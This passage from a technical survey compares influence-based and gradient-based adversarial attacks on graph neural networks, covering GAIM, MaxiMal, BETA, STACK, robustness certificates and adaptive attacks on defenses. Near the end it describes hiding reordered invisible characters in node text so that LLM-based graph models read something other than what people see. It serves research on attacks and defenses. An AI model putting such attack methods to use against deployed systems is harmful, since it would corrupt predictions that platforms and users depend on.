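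### Flickr and Reddit

On the two larger graphs, the attacker altered 0.1% of the nodes (89 images on Flickr and 233 posts on Reddit), changing 5% of each node's features. The "best simple rule" below is whichever of degree, PageRank and betweenness did the most damage.

| Nodes chosen by | Flickr, GCN | Flickr, GAT | Reddit, JKNetMaxpool | Reddit, GCN | Reddit, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.9% | 52.3% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 93.4% |
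| Random | 48.0% | 44.2% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 44.5% |
| Best simple rule | 46.1% | 43.0% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 33.1% |
| GAIM | 44.5% | 40.5% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 16.4% |

The gains on Flickr are small. On Reddit, the GCN lost 21 points of accuracy, or roughly 200 mistakes for every altered post. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the wide limits on the features. The features of these graphs have no natural range, so GAIM let every feature move to the lowest or highest value that any feature takes in the data. A feature that normally varies only a little could move far outside its usual range. A tighter limit for each feature would have been a fairer test of what an attacker could do unnoticed.

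Another reason the GAT results on Reddit are hard to interpret is that altering 233 random posts cut accuracy by more than half, with a standard deviation of about 20 points between trials. The model was evidently so sensitive to the perturbation that the choice of nodes explained only part of the drop in accuracy.

Yang and colleagues left out the four random-walk methods on these graphs, and argued that GAIM scales better because the older methods have complexity $O(M^L)$, with $M$ the number of nodes. They seem to have misread Ma and colleagues' notation, in which $M$ is the random-walk matrix. If $M$ were the number of nodes, running the methods on Pubmed with $L = 4$ would take about $10^{17}$ operations, yet Yang and colleagues ran them there.

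The computation actually takes far fewer operations because most entries of $M$ are zero. The number of operations per multiplication is about the number of nodes times the number of nonzero entries of $M$, or around 2 billion on Pubmed and a few trillion on Reddit. The real obstacle is memory use, but RWCS can avoid this problem. RWCS would take about 100 million additions on Reddit, so Yang and colleagues could have included at least that method.

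### MaxiMal: influence maximization for injected nodes

Many attacks since 2024 inject new nodes, because creating an account is usually easier than changing an existing one, which requires access to it. The attacker fully controls a new node's features but has to choose which existing nodes to connect it to. This choice again determines where a spread starts, because the injected features reach the new node's neighbors first and other nodes through them.

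Zhang, Bao and Pan (2024), in *Maximizing Malicious Influence in Node Injection Attack*, applied influence maximization to this choice. Their attack, MaxiMal, injects a small number of nodes in a strict black-box setting and aims to damage predictions across the whole graph. It selects the injected nodes' neighbors by "susceptible-reverse influence sampling", which uses an analysis of each node's susceptibility to find nodes that can spread malicious information widely. It then adjusts the injected nodes' edges and features using a contrastive loss. Such losses compare the model's internal representations of nodes and usually need no labels, which would suit an attacker without them. Zhang and colleagues report that MaxiMal outperformed earlier attacks on three benchmark datasets.

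Ordinary reverse influence sampling searches backward from random nodes and treats them all alike. Taking susceptibility into account could fix a weakness of the InfMax attacks, which draw every node's threshold from the same distribution and so can't prefer targets that are easy to mislead. *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (2025) gives one definition of susceptibility, for the problem of stopping a rumor from spreading through a network. It simulates the rumor many times and measures how often each person ends up believing it. In a GNN, susceptibility would depend on a node's margin as well as its exposure.

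Reverse sampling could also avoid the memory problem of the InfMax attacks. Since the entries of $M^L$ are random-walk probabilities, an attacker could run $L$-step walks from randomly chosen targets and record where they end, without storing the matrix. Counting how many walks end at each node estimates its RWCS score. The attacker could also run several walks from each target, record their endpoints as a set, and choose nodes so that as many sets as possible contain at least one of them. This would correct for overlap, much as GC-RWCS does.

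### Choosing influential sensors

Other recent attacks choose influential nodes under a budget without using influence maximization. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) presents one such attack, BETA, designed for places such as water treatment plants. A GNN predicts each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of related sensors, and raises an alarm if the real reading is too far from the prediction. The attacker wants to hide a real anomaly at one sensor or cause a false alarm there, but that sensor is well protected, so the attacker can only tamper with a few others.

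The attack has four steps:

1. Query the detector and train a surrogate on its answers.
2. Apply GAFExplainer, a tool for explaining GNN predictions, to find the connections that matter most for the surrogate's output at the target.
3. If these connections involve more sensors than the budget allows, keep those with the highest eigenvector centrality. This measure gives a node a high score if its neighbors have high scores.
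4. Use PGD to change the chosen sensors' readings by at most 0.1, on a scale where each sensor's readings run from 0 to 1.

When the attacker controlled five sensors, the F1 score, which balances missed anomalies against false alarms, fell by an average of 50% for one detector and 36% for another.

Xaviar and Ardakanian also replaced each half of the attack with the corresponding half of a version of Nettack that changes only features. This shows more clearly than GAIM's tests how much each half contributes. The table gives the share of correct decisions at the target for the detector GDN on data from an air-quality network (SJVAir), a water treatment testbed (SWaT) and a water distribution testbed (WADI).

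| Sensors chosen by | Readings changed by | SJVAir | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | 85.7% | 83.6% | 90.2% |
| Nettack | Nettack | 65.6% | 61.1% | 79.9% |
| Nettack | PGD | 61.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |
| BETA | Nettack | 38.5% | 44.3% | 72.8% |
| BETA | PGD | 30.3% | 43.3% | 68.4% |

On all three datasets, improving the choice of sensors reduced accuracy more than improving the changes to their readings. With PGD changing the readings in both cases, BETA's choice of sensors lowered accuracy by a further 31 points on SJVAir, 12 on SWaT and 7 on WADI. Switching from Nettack's changes to PGD never lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The networks have only 41 to 127 nodes, so five sensors are between 4% and 12% of the graph, a much larger share than in the other attacks.

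BETA has a single target, so the problem of reaching many nodes without overlap doesn't arise. Xaviar and Ardakanian justify using eigenvector centrality by pointing out that it governs how far a change spreads through many layers. Their reasoning is close to that behind RWCS, but centrality is a slightly strange criterion for an attacker with one target, because a sensor can be central to the whole network and still have little effect on the target. The explainer is presumably more important, since it looks for connections that matter to the target.

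### Recent injection attacks without influence maximization

Most other injection attacks from this period focus on the new nodes' features and use simpler methods to choose their neighbors. By contrast, *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (2024) chooses the combination of neighbors by modeling how labels spread along the edges, then generates the features. This is closer to Wang and colleagues' use of label propagation in 2020 than to influence maximization.

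Liu and colleagues' attack, QUGIA, targets the whole test set and comes closer to maximizing spread. It ranks nodes by degree, counting only neighbors in the test set, and attacks the highest-ranked first, on the grounds that disturbing a node also disturbs its neighbors. Each injected node connects to the node under attack and to some of its test-set neighbors, chosen at random. The ranking ignores overlap, so two high-ranking nodes can share most of their neighbors.

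QUGIA starts by giving the injected node a copy of the target node's features. It then sets a fixed number of them to extreme values, querying the victim model to learn which changes help. Starting from a copy makes the new node similar to its neighbors, which matters because some defenses delete edges between dissimilar nodes. The attack needs no surrogate model, but a platform might notice the queries.

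Reinforcement learning is another common approach. Zhao and Zhang, in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to pick an injected node's features one at a time, using only query results. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, train an agent to choose features and edges together, for much the same reason Yang and colleagues gave for joining the two steps in GAIM. Their attack, TIRBA, always links the injected node to its target and lets the agent choose any further edges. In the main experiments the budget was one edge, which left the agent none to choose. TIRBA still succeeded on nearly 94% of targets on Pubmed in the best case, so an attacker who can connect a new node directly to each target has little need to find influential nodes.

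The attacker loses that option if it has far fewer nodes and edges than targets. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), which uses language models to write the text of injected nodes, limits both the number of new nodes and the number of edges per node, much as Ma and colleagues limited the number and degree of altered nodes. But it attacks a given set of targets and doesn't try to spread damage over the whole graph. It also calls its setting "strict black-box" even though the attacker knows the true labels of a small part of the test set and trains a surrogate model on them.

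## Influence-based and gradient-based attacks compared

Some recent attacks belong to both families. GAIM, for example, treats the attack as influence maximization but relies on a trained surrogate model. The differences are clearest between attacks that fit clearly into one family, so the table compares the two InfMax attacks with PGD and PR-BCD, which search for edge changes that raise a loss.

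| | InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm | PGD and PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The expected number of mistakes, under assumed thresholds | A smooth loss, such as the tanh margin |
| What changes | The features of a few nodes, usually 1%, excluding the best-connected | Edges anywhere in the graph, often 5% of them |
| Knowledge needed to choose where | The graph | The model's parameters, or labels to train a surrogate |
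| Knowledge needed to choose the change | Labels to train proxy models, or domain knowledge | Nothing more, since an edge can only appear or disappear |
| Guarantee | At least 63% of the best possible value of the assumed objective | None |
| Cost | One selection serves for every victim, but needs a table of all pairs of nodes | Hundreds of passes through the model; PR-BCD stores only a sample of pairs |
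| Transfer to unseen models | The choice of nodes doesn't depend on the victim | Weaker if the edges come from a surrogate |

The guarantee doesn't make the InfMax attacks stronger, because an attack without one can still do more damage if it uses the real model.

### The same sum with different weights

The two families are closer than the table suggests. Suppose a white-box attacker has to follow Ma and colleagues' rules, adding the same vector $\epsilon$ to a few nodes, but can use the gradient of a loss to choose them. Let $m_j$ be target $j$'s margin, $g_j$ the amount by which each unit of weight cuts that margin, and $\ell$ the loss as a function of the margin. Averaged over the ReLUs, altering node $i$ raises the total loss by about

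$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big[-\ell'(m_j)\,g_j\big]\,B_{ji}.$$

The InfMax attacks rank nodes by nearly the same sum. If target $j$ has already received weight $s_j$ and $B_{ji}$ is small, adding node $i$ raises the expected number of mistakes by about

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j'(s_j)\,B_{ji}.$$

Both expressions sum the entries in column $i$ of $B$, each weighted by the importance of its target. The methods differ only in the importance they assign to each target.

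| Method | Importance of target $j$ |
|---|---|
| RWCS | The same for every target |
| InfMax-Unif | Constant until the target has received weight $a$, then 0 |
| InfMax-Norm | Proportional to $e^{-s_j^2/2\sigma^2}$ |
| Gradient of the cross-entropy (two classes) | $g_j/(1+e^{m_j})$ |
| Gradient of the tanh margin | $g_j\,(1-\tanh^2 m_j)$ |

The influence score used by RWCS is a gradient with everything that depends on the model averaged out, so all targets are equally important. The InfMax attacks add saturation, which makes a target less important as it receives more weight. A gradient attacker with the tanh margin gets a similar effect by recomputing the margins after each choice, because the tanh flattens once a prediction is wrong by a wide margin.

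An attacker who knows the model can also ignore targets that are almost impossible to flip. Suppose two targets have margins of 0.1 and 5, and the attacker hasn't yet sent weight to either. The InfMax attacks treat them alike, but with equal $g_j$, the tanh margin makes the first about 5,000 times as important as the second.

A gradient describes small changes, so the version without saturation should do best when the perturbation is weak. Ma and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2021. At very low perturbation strengths, RWCS sometimes did more damage than InfMax-Unif, for example against a GCN.

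The comparison also suggests a cheaper version of InfMax-Norm, which isn't in any of the papers. Backpropagation never builds a table of all pairs of nodes, and the attacker doesn't need one either:

1. Give each target its current importance, and pass these numbers backward along the edges $L$ times. Every node then has its score.
2. Select the allowed node with the highest score.
3. Pass a weight of 1 forward from that node $L$ times to find how much each target receives from it, and update the importances.
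4. Repeat until there are $r$ nodes.

On Reddit, choosing 233 posts this way with $L = 4$ would take about 40 billion additions, fewer than the ordinary version needs on the much smaller Pubmed. But the scores are accurate only if each node sends a target much less weight than $\sigma$. This is more likely on Reddit, where posts have many neighbors, than on Cora.

### Transfer and the choice of features

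An attacker who computes a gradient on one model risks finding changes that work only on that model. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, saw an extreme case when they attacked ProGNN, a defense that learns a cleaned-up version of the graph during training. They used PGD to find harmful edges for a trained copy, then trained a new copy on the altered graph. The attack worked only if both copies started from the same random seed. To address this, they trained several models with different seeds and used a randomly chosen one at each step of PGD.

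This remedy averages over models, as the influence score does in theory. The score also averages over ReLU patterns and labels, without training any model. In the 2021 experiments, the same node-selection method worked on GCN, GAT and JK-Net, though the size of the effect varied a lot.

But only the choice of nodes transfers in this way. Nearly all published tests of influence-based attacks used a trained model's gradients or weights to choose features, so the damage they measured reflects that choice as well as the influence-based choice of nodes.

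Gradient-based attacks that do not need the victim model also blur the distinction. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presents one such attack, BBGA, which uses gradients to change edges but never queries the victim. It replaces the true labels with guessed ones, called pseudo-labels.

### Head-to-head evidence

No published experiment seems to compare influence-based selection of nodes with white-box gradient selection. Ma and colleagues derived RWCS from the white-box problem in 2020, but they used only random selection and centrality scores as baselines because, they argued, no existing attack on GNNs could operate under their restrictions. The 2021 paper and Yang and colleagues added earlier influence-based attacks as baselines, but not an attack that uses the victim's gradients.

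Leaving out that attacker is reasonable if the question is which method a real bot operator should use, but it doesn't show how much more damage the operator could do by knowing the model. On Cora, a white-box attacker could test this by trying each of the roughly 2,400 allowed nodes, counting the actual mistakes, keeping the best node and repeating 27 times. That takes about 66,000 runs of a two-layer GCN, at milliseconds each. The attacker could break ties with the tanh margin, since there may be steps where no single node causes a new mistake. This greedy search would have no approximation guarantee, because returns can increase when the thresholds are known, but it would be a much more demanding comparison than degree or PageRank.

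Comparing results from separate papers is harder, because gradient-based attacks usually change edges. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that in Zügner and colleagues' experiments with Nettack, an attacker had to change about 100 features to match the effect of changing 5 edges. At that ratio, GAIM's roughly 700 word changes on Cora would have about the same effect as changing 35 edges.

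GAIM's changes lowered a GCN's accuracy by 18.7 points. PR-BCD lowered it by a similar 18.2 points on Cora-ML, but changed 10% of the edges, or about 800. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different versions of Cora and separately trained models. Still, the gap in how much each attack changed is so large that the exchange rate between word and edge changes probably doesn't apply here. Nettack attacks one target at a time, while a word change in a well-chosen document can affect many neighbors at once. Nettack also limits which words the attacker may add, a restriction GAIM lacks.

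Neither count measures the difficulty of the attack very well. An operator can rewrite 25 profiles if they control those accounts, but usually can't create or delete 800 connections between other people.

### Strict black-box attacks on edges

An attacker can also change edges without seeing the model. *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, AAAI 2022) presents such an attack, called STACK. The attacker can't see the model's parameters or any labels, can't query the model, and doesn't know whether it is a GNN. The paper's example is a bank's credit risk model, which customers never see but might want to fool.

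With no predictions to change, the attacker tries to alter how information moves through the graph. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix with each node joined to itself, and $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees. Xu and colleagues define a family of averaging matrices, or graph filters,

$$P = D^{-\alpha} A\, D^{\alpha-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. They look for a limited number of edge flips that maximize

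$$\big\lVert (P')^k - P^k \big\rVert_F,$$

the square root of the summed squared changes in the entries of $P^k$. Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ gives Kipf and Welling's weights. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives plain averaging, so $P$ is the random-walk matrix $M$, and with $k = L$ the objective is the change in the influence matrix $B$ itself. The InfMax attacks take $B$ as fixed and choose which nodes to alter, whereas STACK changes $B$.

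For example, on the path A–B–C with plain averaging and $k = 1$, adding the edge A–C changes the filter by 0.58, and deleting B–C changes it by 0.82. Deleting B–C would therefore score higher under STACK's original objective, and it also had the larger effect on C's output in the earlier example.

The best flips could depend on $\alpha$, which the attacker doesn't know. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the objective with a lower bound that depends only on the eigenvalues of $P$, which are the same for every $\alpha$. They then approximate how each flip changes the eigenvalues instead of recomputing them. The algorithm restarts from time to time to keep errors from building up.

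STACK lowered the Macro-F1 score, which gives every class equal weight, by 5.5% in node classification and 29.5% in graph classification, where the model labels whole graphs. The weaker result for nodes makes sense because a large change in the filter may not cause mistakes. If an edge flip replaces one neighbor with another that has nearly the same features, the entries of $P$ change but the average barely does. STACK can't distinguish such a flip from a harmful one because its objective uses neither features nor labels.

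An earlier method, GF-Attack, also targets the graph filter. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) describes it as needing neither labels nor predictions. But Ma and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it needs node embeddings, the numbers a model computes for each node, and their own setting forbids access to these. Xu and colleagues class it as "restricted black-box" because it needs some knowledge of the model type. They also say it ignores how one edge flip changes the effect of another, which STACK takes into account.

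Of these attacks, only STACK has published tests that clearly meet the strict black-box standard throughout, because the InfMax tests used labels to build the perturbation vector.

### How many predictions can one attack change?

A robustness certificate guarantees that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction, whereas a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. Attacks therefore give an upper limit on a model's robustness, and certificates give a lower limit.

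Most robustness certificates cover one node at a time. Adding them up exaggerates the threat, because it assumes the attacker can use a different altered graph against each node. *Collective Robustness Certificates*, by Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), instead bounds how many predictions a single altered graph can change.

Suppose a network has 50 separate groups of ten accounts, and each prediction is safe as long as the attacker makes at most four feature changes within its group. The attacker can make ten changes in total. An ordinary certificate can't guarantee any prediction, because ten changes in the same group could alter it. But the attacker needs at least five changes per group, so predictions can change in at most two groups, or 20 accounts. At least 480 predictions are therefore safe, though nobody can say in advance which ones.

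In general, Schuchardt and colleagues let $b_i$ be the number of feature changes at node $i$ and $R_j$ the set of nodes that can affect target $j$. The ordinary certificate supplies $p_j$, the smallest number of changes for which it can no longer guarantee the prediction. With a total budget of $q$ changes, the attacker's best result is at most

$$\max_{b,\,t}\ \sum_{j} t_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in R_j} b_i \ge p_j t_j, \qquad \sum_i b_i \le q,$$

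where $t_j$ is 1 if target $j$ loses its guarantee and 0 otherwise.

This is again a threshold problem, in which altered nodes contribute to targets and a target is treated as successfully attacked once it has received enough. In Ma and colleagues' version, each altered node contributes a fractional weight $B_{ji}$, and the thresholds are unknown. The certificate instead counts every change within reach fully and uses known thresholds that are deliberately cautious. It also needs an upper bound on what any attack can achieve, whereas the InfMax methods only look for one good attack. Schuchardt and colleagues compute that bound quickly by allowing fractional values of $b_i$ and $t_j$. This gives the modeled attacker more options than a real one has, so the guarantee stays valid but becomes weaker.

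The certificate was tested on a GCN with randomized smoothing, which predicts the most common answer over many randomly altered copies of the input. On Citeseer, the average number of feature deletions it could certify against rose from 7 to 352. With a different base certificate, on an ordinary GCN and for feature additions, the average rose from 17 to 971. These averages cover all budgets, each weighted by the share of nodes certified at that budget. Each Citeseer certificate took less than half a second.

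The certificate can also limit the number of nodes the attacker controls, the same restriction Ma and colleagues placed on their attacker. Schuchardt and colleagues tested this limit with edge deletions on Cora-ML, allowing up to 16 deletions at each controlled node. Beyond a certain total budget, the share of safe predictions stopped falling because the attacker had no useful deletions left to make.

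Nobody seems to have compared such a certificate with an influence-based attack on the same model. Together, they would give upper and lower bounds on the damage that the worst possible attack could do. GAIM on Citeseer would suit this comparison because the dataset's features are binary, as the certificate requires. GAIM's budget there is about 2,400 feature changes across 33 documents, far above the averages that Schuchardt and colleagues certified. However, limiting the number of controlled nodes and the changes at each one could make the certificate much stronger. The certificate can't cover the 2021 attack as published, because that attack adds 10 to a feature, which isn't a binary change.

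The method depends on each prediction using only a small part of the graph. If the attacker can add edges, almost any node can affect the prediction for any other, and the collective certificate is no better than adding up the individual ones. The same would happen with a very deep GNN, so a seven-layer JK-Net on a small, well-connected graph would probably gain little from the collective certificate.

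### Gradient attacks on defended models

Most proposed defenses lack certificates, and their designers test them against existing attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues reviewed 49 defenses and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defense. They chose seven popular defenses before running any experiments and built adaptive attacks for each. Under these attacks, most of the seven defenses were little or no more robust than an ordinary GCN, and some were less robust.

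SVD-GCN, one of the seven defenses, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the broad pattern of connections and removes most of the edges that Nettack adds. A standard gradient attack works poorly against it because the derivatives through this step are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore treated the approximation of the original graph as fixed and multiplied each proposed edge change by an estimate of how much of it would remain after the approximation. Their gradient attack could then search among edges that the defense wouldn't remove. They tested the attack against the real defense, and in two of their settings the model's accuracy fell to 24% and 9%.

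The example illustrates a weakness of many defenses. They look for a property that separates harmful edges from normal ones, such as a link between dissimilar nodes, so an attacker who knows the property can choose edges that look normal. *GPromptShield* (2026) makes the same criticism and describes an alternative by Li and colleagues, who train a detector on attack-generated edges to recognize edges unlike the original ones. This avoids relying on one hand-picked property, but the detector still learns from edges, which the influence-based attacks leave unchanged.

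Researchers have given much less attention to defenses against feature changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven defenses, only one of which comes from a paper that discusses such changes. No published work seems to test RWCS, GC-RWCS, the InfMax attacks or GAIM against a model with a dedicated defense.

Some existing defenses might easily stop the 2021 attack. GNNGuard, another of the seven, filters out neighbors whose features have low cosine similarity to the node's own. Two Cora documents with 20 words each, four of them shared, have a similarity of 0.2. If the attacker adds or subtracts 10 in about 29 entries of one document, those entries dominate its features. Its similarity to a neighbor that contains one of the raised words and none of the other altered words is then about 0.04. GNNGuard would probably ignore the altered document, which would keep the perturbation from spreading.

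An adaptive attacker could respond with smaller changes that preserve the similarity. These would raise the thresholds, so the attacker would need to send more weight to each target, and the best choice of nodes could change. Testing an influence-based attack on a defended model therefore requires adapting both the perturbation and the assumed thresholds.

### Language models, heterophilous graphs and transformers

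Olatunji and colleagues study a newer kind of model and cite Ma and colleagues' 2020 paper for their threat model, but they don't test any influence-based attacks.

The results suggest that feature attacks deserve more attention. The researchers inserted invisible characters that change the order of text on a screen, so a person sees the original text but a language model reads something different. To find harmful insertions, they looked for ones that greatly changed a translation program's French output. The table shows the accuracy of LLaGA and of GraphPrompter, which gives a language model both a node's text and the output of a GNN. Both attacks made their changes after training.

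| Dataset and model | No attack | Metattack on edges | Reordered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, LLaGA | 71% | 50% | 20% |
| Citeseer, GraphPrompter | 70% | 56% | 27% |
| Pubmed, LLaGA | 90% | 73% | 28% |
| Pubmed, GraphPrompter | 90% | 77% | 42% |

The text attack did far more damage in every case, although its budget isn't comparable with Metattack's, which was 10% of the edges. Olatunji and colleagues also report that defenses based on feature similarity fail when the attacker corrupts the features. Their defense uses a language model to repair the text, then removes edges between dissimilar nodes. These results don't show which nodes an attacker should choose if they can alter only a few.

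Influence-based attacks seem to be untested on heterophilous graphs, where neighbors usually belong to different classes. The InfMax attacks can still run on these graphs because the random-walk weights don't depend on labels. However, if an altered node's neighbors belong to several classes, a single perturbation vector may cause misclassifications at some and reinforce correct predictions at others. GC-RWCS has another problem because its rule for removing neighbors relies on connected nodes being alike.

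In graph transformers, every node can draw on every other node, with weights that depend on the features, so the influence matrix $M^L$ may not accurately show which nodes influence which others. The InfMax attacks worked on GAT, which also learns its weights from the features but uses only a node's neighbors. Yang and colleagues leave extending GAIM to transformers for future work.
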